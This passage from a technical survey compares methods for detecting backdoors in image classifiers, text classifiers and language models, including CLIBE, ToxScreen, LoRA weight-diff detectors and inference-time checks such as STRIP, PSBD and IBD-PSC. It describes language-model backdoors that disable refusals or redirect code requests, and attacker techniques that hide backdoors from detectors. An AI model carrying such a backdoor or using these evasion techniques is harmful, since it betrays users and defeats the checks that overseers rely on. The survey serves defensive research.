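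| Blend (faint pattern over the whole image) | 59 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 34 | 48 | 59 |
| IAD (different trigger for each image) | 0 | 54 | 59 |
| Bpp (coarser colours) | 9 | 50 | 58 |

BAN detected 290 of the 300 backdoored classifiers, or 96.7%, and flagged none of the 60 clean ones. This is much stronger evidence of a low false positive rate than titration's results on five clean networks, though the true rate could still be nearly 5%. BAN also made no mistakes on another 60 classifiers trained on larger images, 20 of them clean. It took about a minute for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 19 minutes for one trained on 200 classes of ImageNet photographs.

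Neural Cleanse did slightly better than BAN on the faint pattern, so the newer method isn't better against every backdoor. The comparison also depended on how Xu and colleagues set up the competing methods. The BTI-DBF column shows a version they corrected by adding the mask penalty. On one of the three designs, the original found none of the 20 Blend backdoors and five of the 20 BadNets ones. Unicorn, another competing method, flagged every network, including the clean ones, until Xu and colleagues changed its settings.

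BAN also has settings that need careful tuning. In one example, the mask's total size, which could be at most 8,192, fell from 7,898 at $\lambda = 0.7$ to 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9. Xu and colleagues used 0.75, in the middle of this drop. They point out that a tester can choose $\lambda$ from the mask's size, without knowing whether the network has a backdoor. They also used different noise limits $\epsilon$ for different datasets, 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet photographs, so a tester with a new kind of data would have to find a suitable value.

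### Several targets at once

All these tests become harder to interpret if the backdoor has many target labels. In an "all-to-all" attack, the trigger shifts every image to the next label, so the network labels cats as dogs, dogs as foxes, and so on. Suppose a tester has 100 images for each of ten labels, and the neuron noise sets off the backdoor in all of them. Each label still receives 100 images, as it would in a clean network that made no errors, so no label receives an unusual share. The tester has to check each class separately to notice that, for example, the network labeled every cat as a dog.

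Neuron noise can still help remove such a backdoor, even though the backdoor is hard to recognise from the counts. ANP reduced the success rate of one all-to-all attack from 92.9% to 0.9%. BAN's repair method, which retrains the network while the noise is on, reduced the success rates of three others to between 1.1% and 1.4%.

Wang and colleagues designed DTInspector to handle several triggers and targets. It relies on their finding that poisoned training images tend to get higher confidence than clean ones. In one experiment, when the trigger worked 85% of the time, average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned images and 0.92 on clean ones with the same label. The gap is too small to be a reliable test by itself, so DTInspector magnifies it in four steps.

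1. For each label, the tester picks the 50 training images with the highest confidence and the 50 with the lowest.
2. The tester searches for a patch that changes the network's answer on most of the high-confidence images. With patch pixels $P$ and a mask $M$ that sets where they go, each image $x$ becomes $(1-M) \odot x + M \odot P$.
3. The tester puts the same patch on the low-confidence images and records the transfer ratio, the share whose answers change.
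4. The tester looks for labels with an unusually low transfer ratio.

For a clean label, the patch has to disrupt the images' real features, so it should work on both the high-confidence and low-confidence images. For a target label, many of the high-confidence images contain the trigger, and the easiest way to change how the model classifies them is to cover it. A patch that does this has little effect on the low-confidence images, because they don't contain the trigger.

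To decide whether a ratio is unusually low, DTInspector divides the ratio's distance from the median by the typical distance and flags the network if the result exceeds 3.5. If nine labels have ratios of 90% to 98% in steps of one point and the tenth has 20%, the tenth label's result is about 20 with the usual scaling. But if half the labels had ratios of 20%, the median would lie midway between the two groups and no label would stand out. The method therefore assumes that the attacker has targeted only a minority of the labels, which isn't true of an all-to-all attack.

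DTInspector gave the right result for 16 of 17 combinations of attack and dataset, and it found the three complicated backdoors that ABS missed. It also worked with triggers as large as 22 by 22 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, while Neural Cleanse failed at 13 by 13 and above. DTInspector failed when the attacker poisoned 0.06% or less of the training data, about 30 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Wang and colleagues consider such attacks less effective, but the trigger in this one still worked 66% of the time, which would be enough for many attackers.

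The biggest limitation is that the tester needs the training data, including the poisoned images. A company that trained its own classifier on pictures from the web would have this data, but someone who downloaded a finished classifier generally wouldn't, so ABS or BAN is a more realistic option for them.

### Too few images and small networks

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, tested how few clean images ANP's search for worst-case noise needs. With enough images, the noise pushed a backdoored ResNet-18 towards the attacker's label, as expected. With only ten, the network's answers were spread fairly evenly over all the labels, so the sign of a backdoor disappeared. With so few images, the search can probably find many ways to cause errors unrelated to the backdoor.

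The noise also failed to reveal the target in a small VGG network, even with more images. Repairing this network using ANP with 5,000 clean images removed a patch backdoor but lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 77.3%. With 50 images, accuracy fell to 49.8%. Chai and Chen attribute the drop to the batch normalisation layers, where removing one neuron cuts off a whole channel of information that a small network needs.

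Their alternative, adversarial weight masking, moves the disturbance back to the image. It searches for a single change $\Delta$ that causes the most errors when added to every image, on the theory that this change will resemble the trigger or at least have a similar effect. It then gives every weight $\theta$ its own mask, so that it can weaken part of a neuron without removing all of it:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^d} \Big[ \alpha L(x;\, m \odot \theta) + \beta \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert_1 \le \tau} L(x + \Delta;\, m \odot \theta) + \gamma \lVert m \rVert_1 \Big] .$$

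Here $d$ is the number of weights, $\tau$ limits the size of the image change, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each term.

With one image per label, weight masking lowered the success rates of five backdoors in ResNet-18 to between 8.7% and 10.7%. The expected rate for a network without a backdoor in this experiment is 10%. ANP left the rates at between 13.9% and 76.2%. Accuracy fell from about 88% to between 70% and 78% with weight masking, and to between 50% and 68% with ANP. Both are repair methods and don't determine whether the network had a backdoor.

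### Sensitivity to settings

In Wu and Wang's own results, a more thorough search for harmful noise didn't always expose a backdoor more reliably. The table gives the success rate of a Blend backdoor after an attempt to remove it with ANP, for different noise limits and numbers of search steps per round.

| Noise limit $\epsilon$ | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.2% | 13.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
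| 0.4 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 31.3% |

With a low limit, a single step is too weak to separate the backdoor's neurons from the others. With a high limit, a long search makes so many neurons look sensitive that the method fails to isolate the ones that matter. A tester who didn't know the trigger couldn't measure these success rates and would have to choose the settings by trying them on backdoors planted for practice. Wu and Wang recommend this and found that the same settings worked across several attacks.

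A later experiment raises doubts about how well those settings work elsewhere. After Xu and colleagues ran ANP with its default settings, a Blend backdoor still worked 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% in the original experiment. Both teams used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, poisoned 5% of the training images and blended in a random pattern at 20% strength. A shortage of clean images probably does not fully explain the difference, because Wu and Wang had reduced the success rate to an average of 5.7% with only 50 clean images. ANP did work against the small patch in Xu and colleagues' test, reducing its success rate to 2.1%.

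The method was even less stable outside image classification. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) planted backdoors in diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If the starting noise contained the trigger, the model produced a picture the attacker had chosen. By analogy with classifiers, worst-case noise on the weights should make the model produce that picture without the trigger.

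Chou and colleagues first had to change the method, because noise proportional to the weights made the gradients grow out of control. They then measured the mean squared error between the recovered picture and the attacker's. For a model with 5% poisoned data and a learning rate (the size of each search step) of 0.0001, the error fell from 0.062 to 0.030 by the third pass through the data. By the fifth pass it had risen to 0.106, and the recovered picture had turned black. At a learning rate of 0.0002, the error rose steadily from 0.114 to 0.163. They could identify the best pass only because they had the attacker's picture to compare with. A real tester wouldn't have it, and would have to guess from the recovered pictures when to stop.

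## Screening a language model for a backdoor

Tests for image classifiers rely on inputs that can change by tiny amounts and on a short list of possible answers. Language models generally have neither. A tester can brighten a pixel by 1% but can't change a word by 1%. The tester could instead slightly change the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any word, so a trigger found this way may be impossible to type.

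A language model's answers are an even bigger obstacle, because BAN finds a backdoor by counting how many images the noise pushes to each label. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and the attacker may want a shell command, a negative opinion of one person or simply the absence of a refusal, none of which is a label that a tester could count. Some language models, such as toxicity filters, do sort text into fixed classes, but often only two, and a tester can't identify an outlier from two counts.

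The trigger may also have no fixed wording. Early text backdoors used a set word or phrase, which trigger inversion (a search for the words that set off the backdoor) can often recover. Newer attacks use "dynamic" triggers, such as a poetic style or a sentence structure. For example, an attacker might rewrite "I stay at home when it rains" as "When it rains, I stay at home". The trigger is the subordinate clause at the front, so the next triggered sentence may share no words with this one.

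### How CLIBE works

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one behind the seven-neuron edit) avoids these problems by changing the model's weights rather than the text. It finds a small weight change that makes a text classifier give a chosen wrong answer on a few passages, then checks how the same change affects other passages.

As with ANP's noise, the easiest such change in a backdoored model activates the backdoor's dormant neurons, so it should have about the same effect on every passage. In a clean model, the search has to rely on quirks of the few passages it started with, so the effect on other passages is inconsistent.

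The test has five steps:

1. The tester gathers ordinary text on the classifier's subject, for instance from Wikipedia, and keeps up to 500 passages per label that the suspect classifies with high confidence, such as 90% or more.
2. For a source label $s$ and a target label $t$, the tester takes a sixth of the passages with label $s$, up to a maximum of 80.
3. The tester searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model label these passages $t$. It changes three weight matrices in one attention layer from $W$ to $(1+\delta) \odot W$, and no column of $\delta$ may be longer than a limit $\epsilon$.
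4. The tester applies $\delta$ while the model reads the remaining passages with label $s$, and records how far the target's logit leads or trails the best of the others: $d(x) = z_t(x) - \max_{y \neq t} z_y(x)$.
5. The tester measures how tightly these differences cluster.

The search in step 3 minimises

$$\sum_x \max\big({-d(x)},\, -1\big) - \sum_{x,\,x'} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) ,$$

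where $f(x)$ is the model's internal summary of a passage and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two summaries point the same way. The first term stops rewarding a passage once the target leads by 1. The second pulls the summaries together, because triggered texts tend to look alike inside a backdoored model.

With so many weights and at most 80 passages, the search could easily succeed on a clean model too. CLIBE therefore lets the changed layer affect only the first ten tokens of a passage. For the other positions, it substitutes values that the unmodified model computed from another passage.

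For step 5, the tester sorts the $N$ logit differences into bins 0.5 wide, counts the number $n_i$ in each bin, and computes the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N} \ln \frac{n_i}{N} .$$

With ten passages, the entropy is 0.90 if six differences fall in one bin, three in another and one in a third, and 2.30 if each falls in its own bin. CLIBE repeats the procedure for every pair of labels and flags the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0, roughly the value for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In one comparison of toxicity filters, the backdoored one scored 1.11 and the clean one 2.89.

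An attacker can lower the average logit difference, which would be the more obvious score, by training a backdoor to give the target label only, say, 60% confidence. Even then, the differences would probably still cluster.

CLIBE treats a model as suspicious if it is first fragile and then rigid. A small weight change is enough to push it towards the target label, and the changed model then responds almost identically whatever the input. Zeng and colleagues prove a version of the fragility claim for a very simple two-layer network. Under their assumptions, no weight change within a certain limit will make the clean network mislabel most inputs, but some change within that limit will make the backdoored network do so.

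### Results on text classifiers

The experiments used 1,080 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from before the chatbot era with at most a few hundred million parameters. The classifiers classified film reviews, Yelp reviews, toxic comments and news topics. The "machine-written" trigger in the table is a continuation that a language model adds to the original text. Each percentage is the average detection rate over 320 backdoored classifiers.

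| Trigger | CLIBE | DBS | PICCOLO | FreeEagle | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 97.2% | 67.8% | 38.4% | 42.8% | 17.5% |
| Writing style | 95.0% | 25.0% | 13.1% | 47.2% | 15.0% |
| Sentence structure | 89.1% | 20.3% | 29.4% | 52.2% | 18.8% |

DBS and PICCOLO use trigger inversion. FreeEagle and MM-BD are image methods that Zeng and colleagues adapted to text, and their poor results support the concern about having too few labels. The comparison favored all four methods over CLIBE, because each could use whichever threshold gave it the best result with at most 10% false positives, while CLIBE's threshold was fixed at 2.0. CLIBE's false positive rate averaged 3.4%, but reached 10% for RoBERTa toxicity filters.

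The perturbation was essential. On the news classifiers, measuring the same entropy without changing any weights detected 2.5% to 37.5% of the backdoors, depending on the trigger and model, compared with 80% to 100% with the perturbation. Using entropy as the statistic mattered less. Dividing the average difference by its standard deviation instead caught every backdoored RoBERTa news classifier, which entropy didn't, but it did worse than entropy on two of the three triggers in BERT.

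Some backdoors were harder to find. When the trigger worked only on texts from one class, CLIBE detected 95.8% of the backdoors triggered by style, 75.0% of those triggered by machine-written text and 58.3% of those triggered by sentence structure. Detection changed little when one model contained two backdoors with different targets, staying between 88.9% and 100%. CLIBE takes the lowest entropy over all pairs of labels, so it doesn't depend on one label standing out from the rest.

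Zeng and colleagues also used CLIBE to scan 49 popular classifiers shared on Hugging Face, and it flagged three. Two had entropies of about 1.9, just under the threshold, and rarely misclassified texts with any of the three kinds of trigger. The third, a toxicity filter with over 190,000 downloads in a month, had an entropy of 1.1 and misclassified 96% of the texts with machine-written continuations. The researchers suspect a planted backdoor. The filter might instead have learned by accident that fluent, rambling text is harmless, a natural trojan that would be the same weakness for anyone relying on it to block abuse.

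On a single consumer graphics card, a CLIBE scan takes about 6 minutes for a classifier with two labels and 13 minutes for one with four. The number of label pairs to check grows with the square of the number of labels, but CLIBE saves time by dropping the less promising pairs early.

### Extending the test to text generators

A text generator has no target label, so in the extended version of CLIBE, the tester chooses a harmful behaviour, such as toxic writing, and trains a separate classifier to recognise it. CLIBE then searches for a weight change that makes the generator's output toxic, using the toxicity score in place of the logit difference. It perturbs a feed-forward layer (the layer of neurons that follows attention) because the triggers in this experiment were fixed words or phrases, and such a layer processes each token separately.

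The extended test detected 152 of 160 text generators that produced toxic output when a certain word or phrase appeared in the prompt. The false positive rate was 5% for one of the five groups of models and zero for the others. But the largest models had only 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

A more basic limit is that the tester must choose which behaviour to test for. A generator that normally writes politely but issues a malicious command after a trigger would probably pass a test for toxicity. The tester would need another classifier for malicious commands, another for biased opinions, and so on, and could still miss the behaviour the attacker planted.

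### No original model and no training data

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) accept that limit and ask what a tester can do with the model's weights and knowledge of which behaviour to worry about, but no original model to compare with and no training data. They built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In some, a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, label them as safe or write very negatively. Others disparaged Elon Musk whenever he came up, so the trigger was his name or any description of him.

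The tests are meant to recover the trigger. Three of them use gradients to search for a short text that brings out the harmful behaviour. None found the planted trigger, but they did find jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even though nobody trained it to respond to them.

A much cruder method did better. It adds each of about 24,000 random tokens in turn to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, Hughes and colleagues included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training, while a real tester would know neither the trigger nor its position. Testing single tokens would also miss a trigger that needs several words.

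Some of the misses were not due to the method, because some of the backdoors barely worked. The strongest trigger for negative writing succeeded only 5% of the time in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B. In other models, ordinary tokens often produced the target behavior too. On one version of Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model that complied with harmful requests, 344 other candidates ranked above the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but carelessly trained clean models can have the same problem.

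To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they use a calculation that is closely related to a perturbation test. Let $B(\theta, x)$ measure how strongly the model's internal signal for refusing is active, given weights $\theta$ and input $x$. The matrix

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

describes how a small change to the input alters the effect of a small change to the weights. Its largest singular value $\sigma_1$ gives the size of the strongest such interaction. When the model refuses a request, the refusal signal depends on many weights and $\sigma_1$ is high. A planted trigger routes the computation around this mechanism, so $\sigma_1$ falls.

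A candidate's score is the ratio of $\sigma_1$ with the candidate to $\sigma_1$ without it. If adding a word lowers $\sigma_1$ from 50 to 15, for example, the word's score is 0.30. Hughes and colleagues report that keeping only candidates with scores of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, their plot averages the triggers over all attacks on a given model, so it doesn't show how many individual triggers would have passed.

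They also removed parts of the models to test whether backdoors are more fragile than general ability. This was true of backdoors that switch off refusals: removing half of the attention heads cut their success rate from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was not true of backdoors that cause negative writing. With 90% of the model removed, MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing, but the rate of negative writing rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%. That rise may reflect a judge reading a badly damaged model's text as gloomy, but it still gives no sign that these backdoors break first.

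Planting a backdoor also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points. Backdoors that target refusal lowered the score, and the two kinds that cause negative writing raised it. But to notice the shift, the tester needs the score of a matching clean model, which isn't available in this scenario.

Hughes and colleagues did not try a weight perturbation like CLIBE's. How well it would work on models of this size is therefore unknown.

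### Reading the weight difference

Many models on public hubs name the model they came from, and a tester who has that base model can study what changed. This is easiest with a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that stores a fine-tune as a separate set of matrices. The adapter already represents the weight difference, so the tester doesn't have to subtract one model's weights from the other's.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a rule as simple as "if you see this word, output that" should change a matrix mainly in one direction. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its main directions. If an adapter's singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the largest makes up 80% of the total, compared with 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3. The researchers computed this share and four other statistics for each of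 four attention matrices, then trained a simple classifier on the 20 numbers.

The classifier made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. It scored better than CLIBE and never runs the model. But it needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned training adapters per family, and the poisoned adapters in the final test used the same two kinds of trigger as those in training. Even with no errors on 50 clean adapters, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 6%. The classifier may also do worse on larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites another detector of this type whose AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for those with 7 billion.

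Khilar needs no poisoned examples and recovers part of the trigger itself. If $\Delta W$ is the change to a matrix in an early layer and $x_k$ is what that matrix receives when the base model reads token $k$, then the length of $\Delta W x_k$ measures how much the fine-tune changed the layer's reaction to that token. Some tokens get large values after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each value with those from a handful of clean fine-tunes:

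$$z_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k} ,$$

where $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the average and standard deviation for that token in comparisons between clean models. A token that scores 5.0 when the clean average is 4.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4 has a $z$ of only 0.5. A token that scores 1.5 when the clean average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1 has a $z$ of 12.

In one model, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the token with the highest $z$ out of 49,152 was "ledger". The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two architectures. The models had under half a billion parameters and answered questions about capital cities. The trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples, and a real attacker would probably put it in far fewer. Restoring all the weights the method had read to their original values left the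 trigger working 97% of the time, so the method finds a trace of the backdoor rather than the backdoor itself.

### Weights, activations and outputs compared

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares three ways of finding what a fine-tune added, using the same backdoored versions of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. The first takes the main directions of the weight difference and translates each into a ranked list of words. The second does the same with the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text. The third lists the words whose logits the suspect model raises most often on ordinary text.

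One of the backdoors made the model bring up whales. The table shows the best rank that any whale-related word reached among 72,558 words, where 1 is the top rank. The ranks for the weights and activations come from the latest of several methods for translating directions into words.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words without the trigger | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
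| Neurons reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained only in matrices that read a layer's input | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Every method failed against at least one attack. In the second row, the attacker trained the model to give whale words very low probability on ordinary prompts, which removed the trace that the activation and output methods rely on. In the third row, the attacker changed the order and scale of the neurons without changing what the model computes, so subtracting one file from the other gave mostly noise. This change would not affect a perturbation test with relative noise, which doesn't depend on the neurons' order or scale. In the last row, the weight method failed because it examines only the matrices that produce a layer's output.

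These ranks measure how clearly a method points to a word the researchers already knew, so they aren't detection rates. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For most backdoors, the target words didn't rank highly in the controls. But for a backdoor that switched off refusals and was trained as a LoRA adapter, refusal words ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, which was true of both models.

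Hughes and colleagues tried a more thorough way to remove traces from ordinary text, which amounts to activation-matched fine-tuning. While the model learns the backdoor from triggered examples, a penalty keeps its activations and output probabilities on clean examples close to those of the base model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}(x_{\text{trig}}) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{activations}}(x_{\text{clean}}) + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{outputs}}(x_{\text{clean}}) .$$

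The attack worked for negative writing in models with up to 7 billion parameters, with an average success rate of about 68%. It mostly failed to switch off refusals, with an average success rate of 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty. Llama-3.1-8B lost about half of its general ability. The reported results cover how well the backdoors worked but not whether any detector missed them, so it is plausible, but unmeasured, that the attack makes backdoors harder to detect.

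### Checking a change against what was requested

A weight difference shows what a fine-tune did, but not whether the customer asked for it. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of the words most affected by a weight change and a short brief on the change's intended purpose. The main backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong host. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). When the brief said that the redirect was intentional, the reviewing model flagged only one of the 47.

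The same reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, but the classifier built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had a perfect score. It had learned from labelled examples of poisoned adapters, while Bulut's reviewer had to spot the harmful behaviour in a list of words.

Running the model helped more than reading its weights. Bulut also ran the base model and the suspect model on six example tasks and listed the words that the suspect made more likely than the base model did. With this list, the reviewer caught 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters, even though the example tasks didn't contain the trigger. An attacker could presumably remove this trace too, as in the whale experiment.

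If the base model is available, the sensible first step is to compare its weights and outputs with those of the suspect model. These comparisons take little compute, and unlike CLIBE's extension to text generators, they don't require guessing the harmful behaviour in advance. They don't help when the base model is unknown or was tampered with before its release. A perturbation test is still possible in those cases, but the best evidence that it works comes from classifiers and small generators.

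### When a model notices the disturbance

Some models can report a disturbance themselves. The models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested could usually identify which of two sentences had received noise or dropout. The experiments limited the disturbance's strength, so the models weren't simply picking out a sentence that had become unreadable.

A model that can detect interference during a run can't necessarily report whether someone has altered its weights. To detect interference, it could compare a disturbed sentence with an undisturbed one processed by the same weights. Altered weights process both sentences, so neither is a clean reference. A backdoor that is inactive on both would also give the model nothing to notice. Detecting interference might help reveal a host that adds noise to part of a conversation, provided the host passes on the model's answer honestly.

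## Catching triggered inputs while the model runs

A backdoor that stays inactive while a tester screens the model must activate when the attacker uses it, so the operator can check each input as it arrives. To do this, the operator disturbs the input or the model and measures whether confidence in the answer changes less than it would for a normal input. The operator can then block a suspicious input and keep using the model.

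### Disturbing the input

These methods build on STRIP (2019), which blends the suspicious image with a series of clean ones and measures the entropy of the model's predictions. Blending a photograph of a dog with pictures of ships, frogs and trucks usually produces varied predictions, so the entropy is high. But if the photograph contains a strong trigger, the model predicts the attacker's label every time and the entropy is close to zero.

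STRIP fails when blending destroys the trigger. In *PSBD*'s tests on CIFAR-10 (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), STRIP flagged every image with a small patch but only 5% of those with the slight warping used by WaNet. It also flagged about 10% of clean images, so for WaNet it did worse than flagging images at random.

SCALE-UP, from 2023, multiplies all the pixel values in an image and flags the image if its label stays the same. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that pixel values can't exceed 255. Brightening an image can therefore turn the area around a white trigger white, which hides the trigger. A purely black and white image doesn't change at all, so it keeps its label and is flagged even if it has no trigger.

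A triggered image can also be too steady under one disturbance and too fragile under another. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, a detector based on this difference. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level that changes the label, or 6 if none does. It then takes the standard deviation of the 15 results.

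Suppose a clean photograph changes label at levels 3, 3, 4 and 3 under four corruptions. The standard deviation of these levels is 0.43. A triggered photograph might change label at levels 6, 1, 6 and 2, because two of the corruptions leave the trigger intact and the other two destroy it. The standard deviation is then 2.28, although the average level is only slightly higher.

TeCo needs only the model's predicted labels, so it works on a model accessible only through an interface. Its average AUC was 0.943 across seven attacks, five datasets and several network designs. But it can take 75 extra model runs per image, and with one fixed threshold for all attacks, it classified only about 79% of images correctly.

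### PSBD: running the model with and without dropout

PSBD disturbs the network instead of the image. Li and colleagues designed it to find poisoned images in a training set, so the defender first trains a network on the suspect data without dropout. The defender then turns on dropout to examine each training image.

They first tried a simpler method, running each image several times with dropout and taking the standard deviation of the top answer's probability. They expected triggered images to vary least because networks learn triggers easily, and this was true of the small patch. But with WaNet, triggered images sometimes varied as much as clean ones or more, and with another attack, Adaptive-Blend, they varied slightly more. Both attacks add training images that contain the trigger but have the correct label, which makes the trigger harder to isolate. Adding brightening to dropout didn't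 solve the problem, and for WaNet it narrowed the gap further.

PSBD instead compares the disturbed runs with the undisturbed one. If $p_a$ is the probability of the original answer $a$ without dropout and $q_a^{(j)}$ is its probability in the $j$-th of $k$ runs with dropout, the score is

$$\mathrm{PSU}(x) = p_a(x) - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_a^{(j)}(x) .$$

PSU stands for "prediction shift uncertainty", and a low value is suspicious. The following illustration uses made-up probabilities and three runs:

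| | Clean photograph of a dog | Photograph with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without dropout | Dog, 92% | Fox, 99% |
| Same answer with dropout | 3%, 2%, 4% | 98%, 96%, 97% |
| Standard deviation of the three runs | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| PSU | 89 points | 2 points |

The standard deviations are equal because dropout changes the model's answer for the clean photograph every time. This may be partly why the simpler method failed.

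Clean images do seem to behave this way. At a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of the clean CIFAR-10 images changed label in the backdoored networks, nearly always to the attacker's label, while almost none of the triggered images changed. Li and colleagues attribute this to "neuron bias", by which they mean that training leaves some paths through the network biased towards one label. They argue that poisoned data strengthens the paths to the attacker's label, and that these paths determine the label once dropout removes many of the features that identify the object in a clean image. As evidence, they compared the last layer's 512 feature maps for a clean image and for the same image with a trigger. The maps had little in common without dropout but were almost identical with it.

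Clean networks also tend to switch to one particular label under dropout, as they do under worst-case neuron noise. In one clean network, about 60% of the training images that changed label switched to a single class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, most of the clean images that changed label in backdoored networks switched to a class other than the attacker's.

The dropout rate has to be high enough to change the predicted labels of clean images but low enough to leave those of triggered images unchanged, and the defender doesn't know which are which. PSBD therefore uses a small set of clean images from outside the training data. It looks for a rate at which about 80% of these change label and the gap between that share and the share for the whole training set is widest. If 10% of the training set is poisoned and none of those images change label, only 72% of the training set does,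 a gap of 8 points. With 1% poisoned, the gap would be only 0.8 points. For one patch backdoor, the procedure chose a rate of 0.7. An operator without the training data would need another way to set the rate.

PSBD sets its threshold at the 25th percentile of the clean images' scores. Across seven attacks, it caught an average of 99.4% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 95.5% on a set of German traffic signs and 92.9% on Tiny ImageNet, with average false positive rates of 13.6%, 19.2% and 12.1%. In a CIFAR-10 training set with 5,000 poisoned images, a defender would discard about 6,100 clean images to remove nearly all of the poisoned ones. That may be acceptable for cleaning data, but few services could refuse one legitimate request in seven. Because the threshold is a percentile, PSBD will also flag images in an unpoisoned training set.

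### IBD-PSC: amplifying the network

IBD-PSC checks live images. It disturbs the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of batch normalisation, which turns an activation $a$ with stored mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ into

$$b = \gamma\, \frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The operator makes five altered copies of the network. The first multiplies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in the last $k$ normalisation layers, the second does so in the last $k+1$, and so on. If $q_a^{(i)}$ is the original answer's probability with the last $i$ layers amplified, the score is

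$$\mathrm{PSC}(x) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=k}^{k+4} q_a^{(i)}(x) ,$$

and IBD-PSC flags the image if this exceeds 0.9. To continue the illustration, the five copies might give "dog" probabilities of 80%, 45%, 15%, 6% and 4% for the clean photograph, an average of 30%. For the triggered one they might give "fox" 99%, 99%, 98%, 97% and 97%, an average of 98%, so IBD-PSC would flag it.

To choose $k$, the operator amplifies the last layer, then the last two, and so on, until the network mislabels more than 60% of a set of 100 clean images. For one backdoored ResNet-18, which has 20 normalisation layers, this gave $k = 10$.

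Amplifying a single layer is much less reliable. With the first layer's settings multiplied by 5, a network with a patch backdoor gave 96.8% of clean images the attacker's label, but one with WaNet did so for only 10.5%. In a network with a backdoor designed to evade detection, even a factor of 100,000 changed the label of fewer than 1% to the attacker's. Amplifying every layer also works poorly. For the Blend backdoor, it lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.664.

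Hou and colleagues give a theoretical reason why clean images should move to the attacker's label. They assume that the features of each class follow a bell curve. The attacker's class has to include triggered images of every kind as well as its own normal images, so they argue that its curve must be the widest. If $\sigma_t$ is its standard deviation and $\sigma_c$ that of another class, the logarithm of the ratio of the two curves at feature $b$ contains the term

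$$\frac{1}{2} \left( \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2} \right) \lVert b \rVert^2 .$$

This is positive and grows faster than the other terms, so the attacker's class always wins once the features are large enough.

For example, suppose one feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for dogs, and mean −2 and standard deviation 3 for foxes, the attacker's class. At a value of 2, the dog curve is about 7 times as high as the fox curve. If amplification triples the value to 6, the fox curve is about 28 times as high as the dog curve. A triggered image at −4 moves to −12 and is still classified as a fox.

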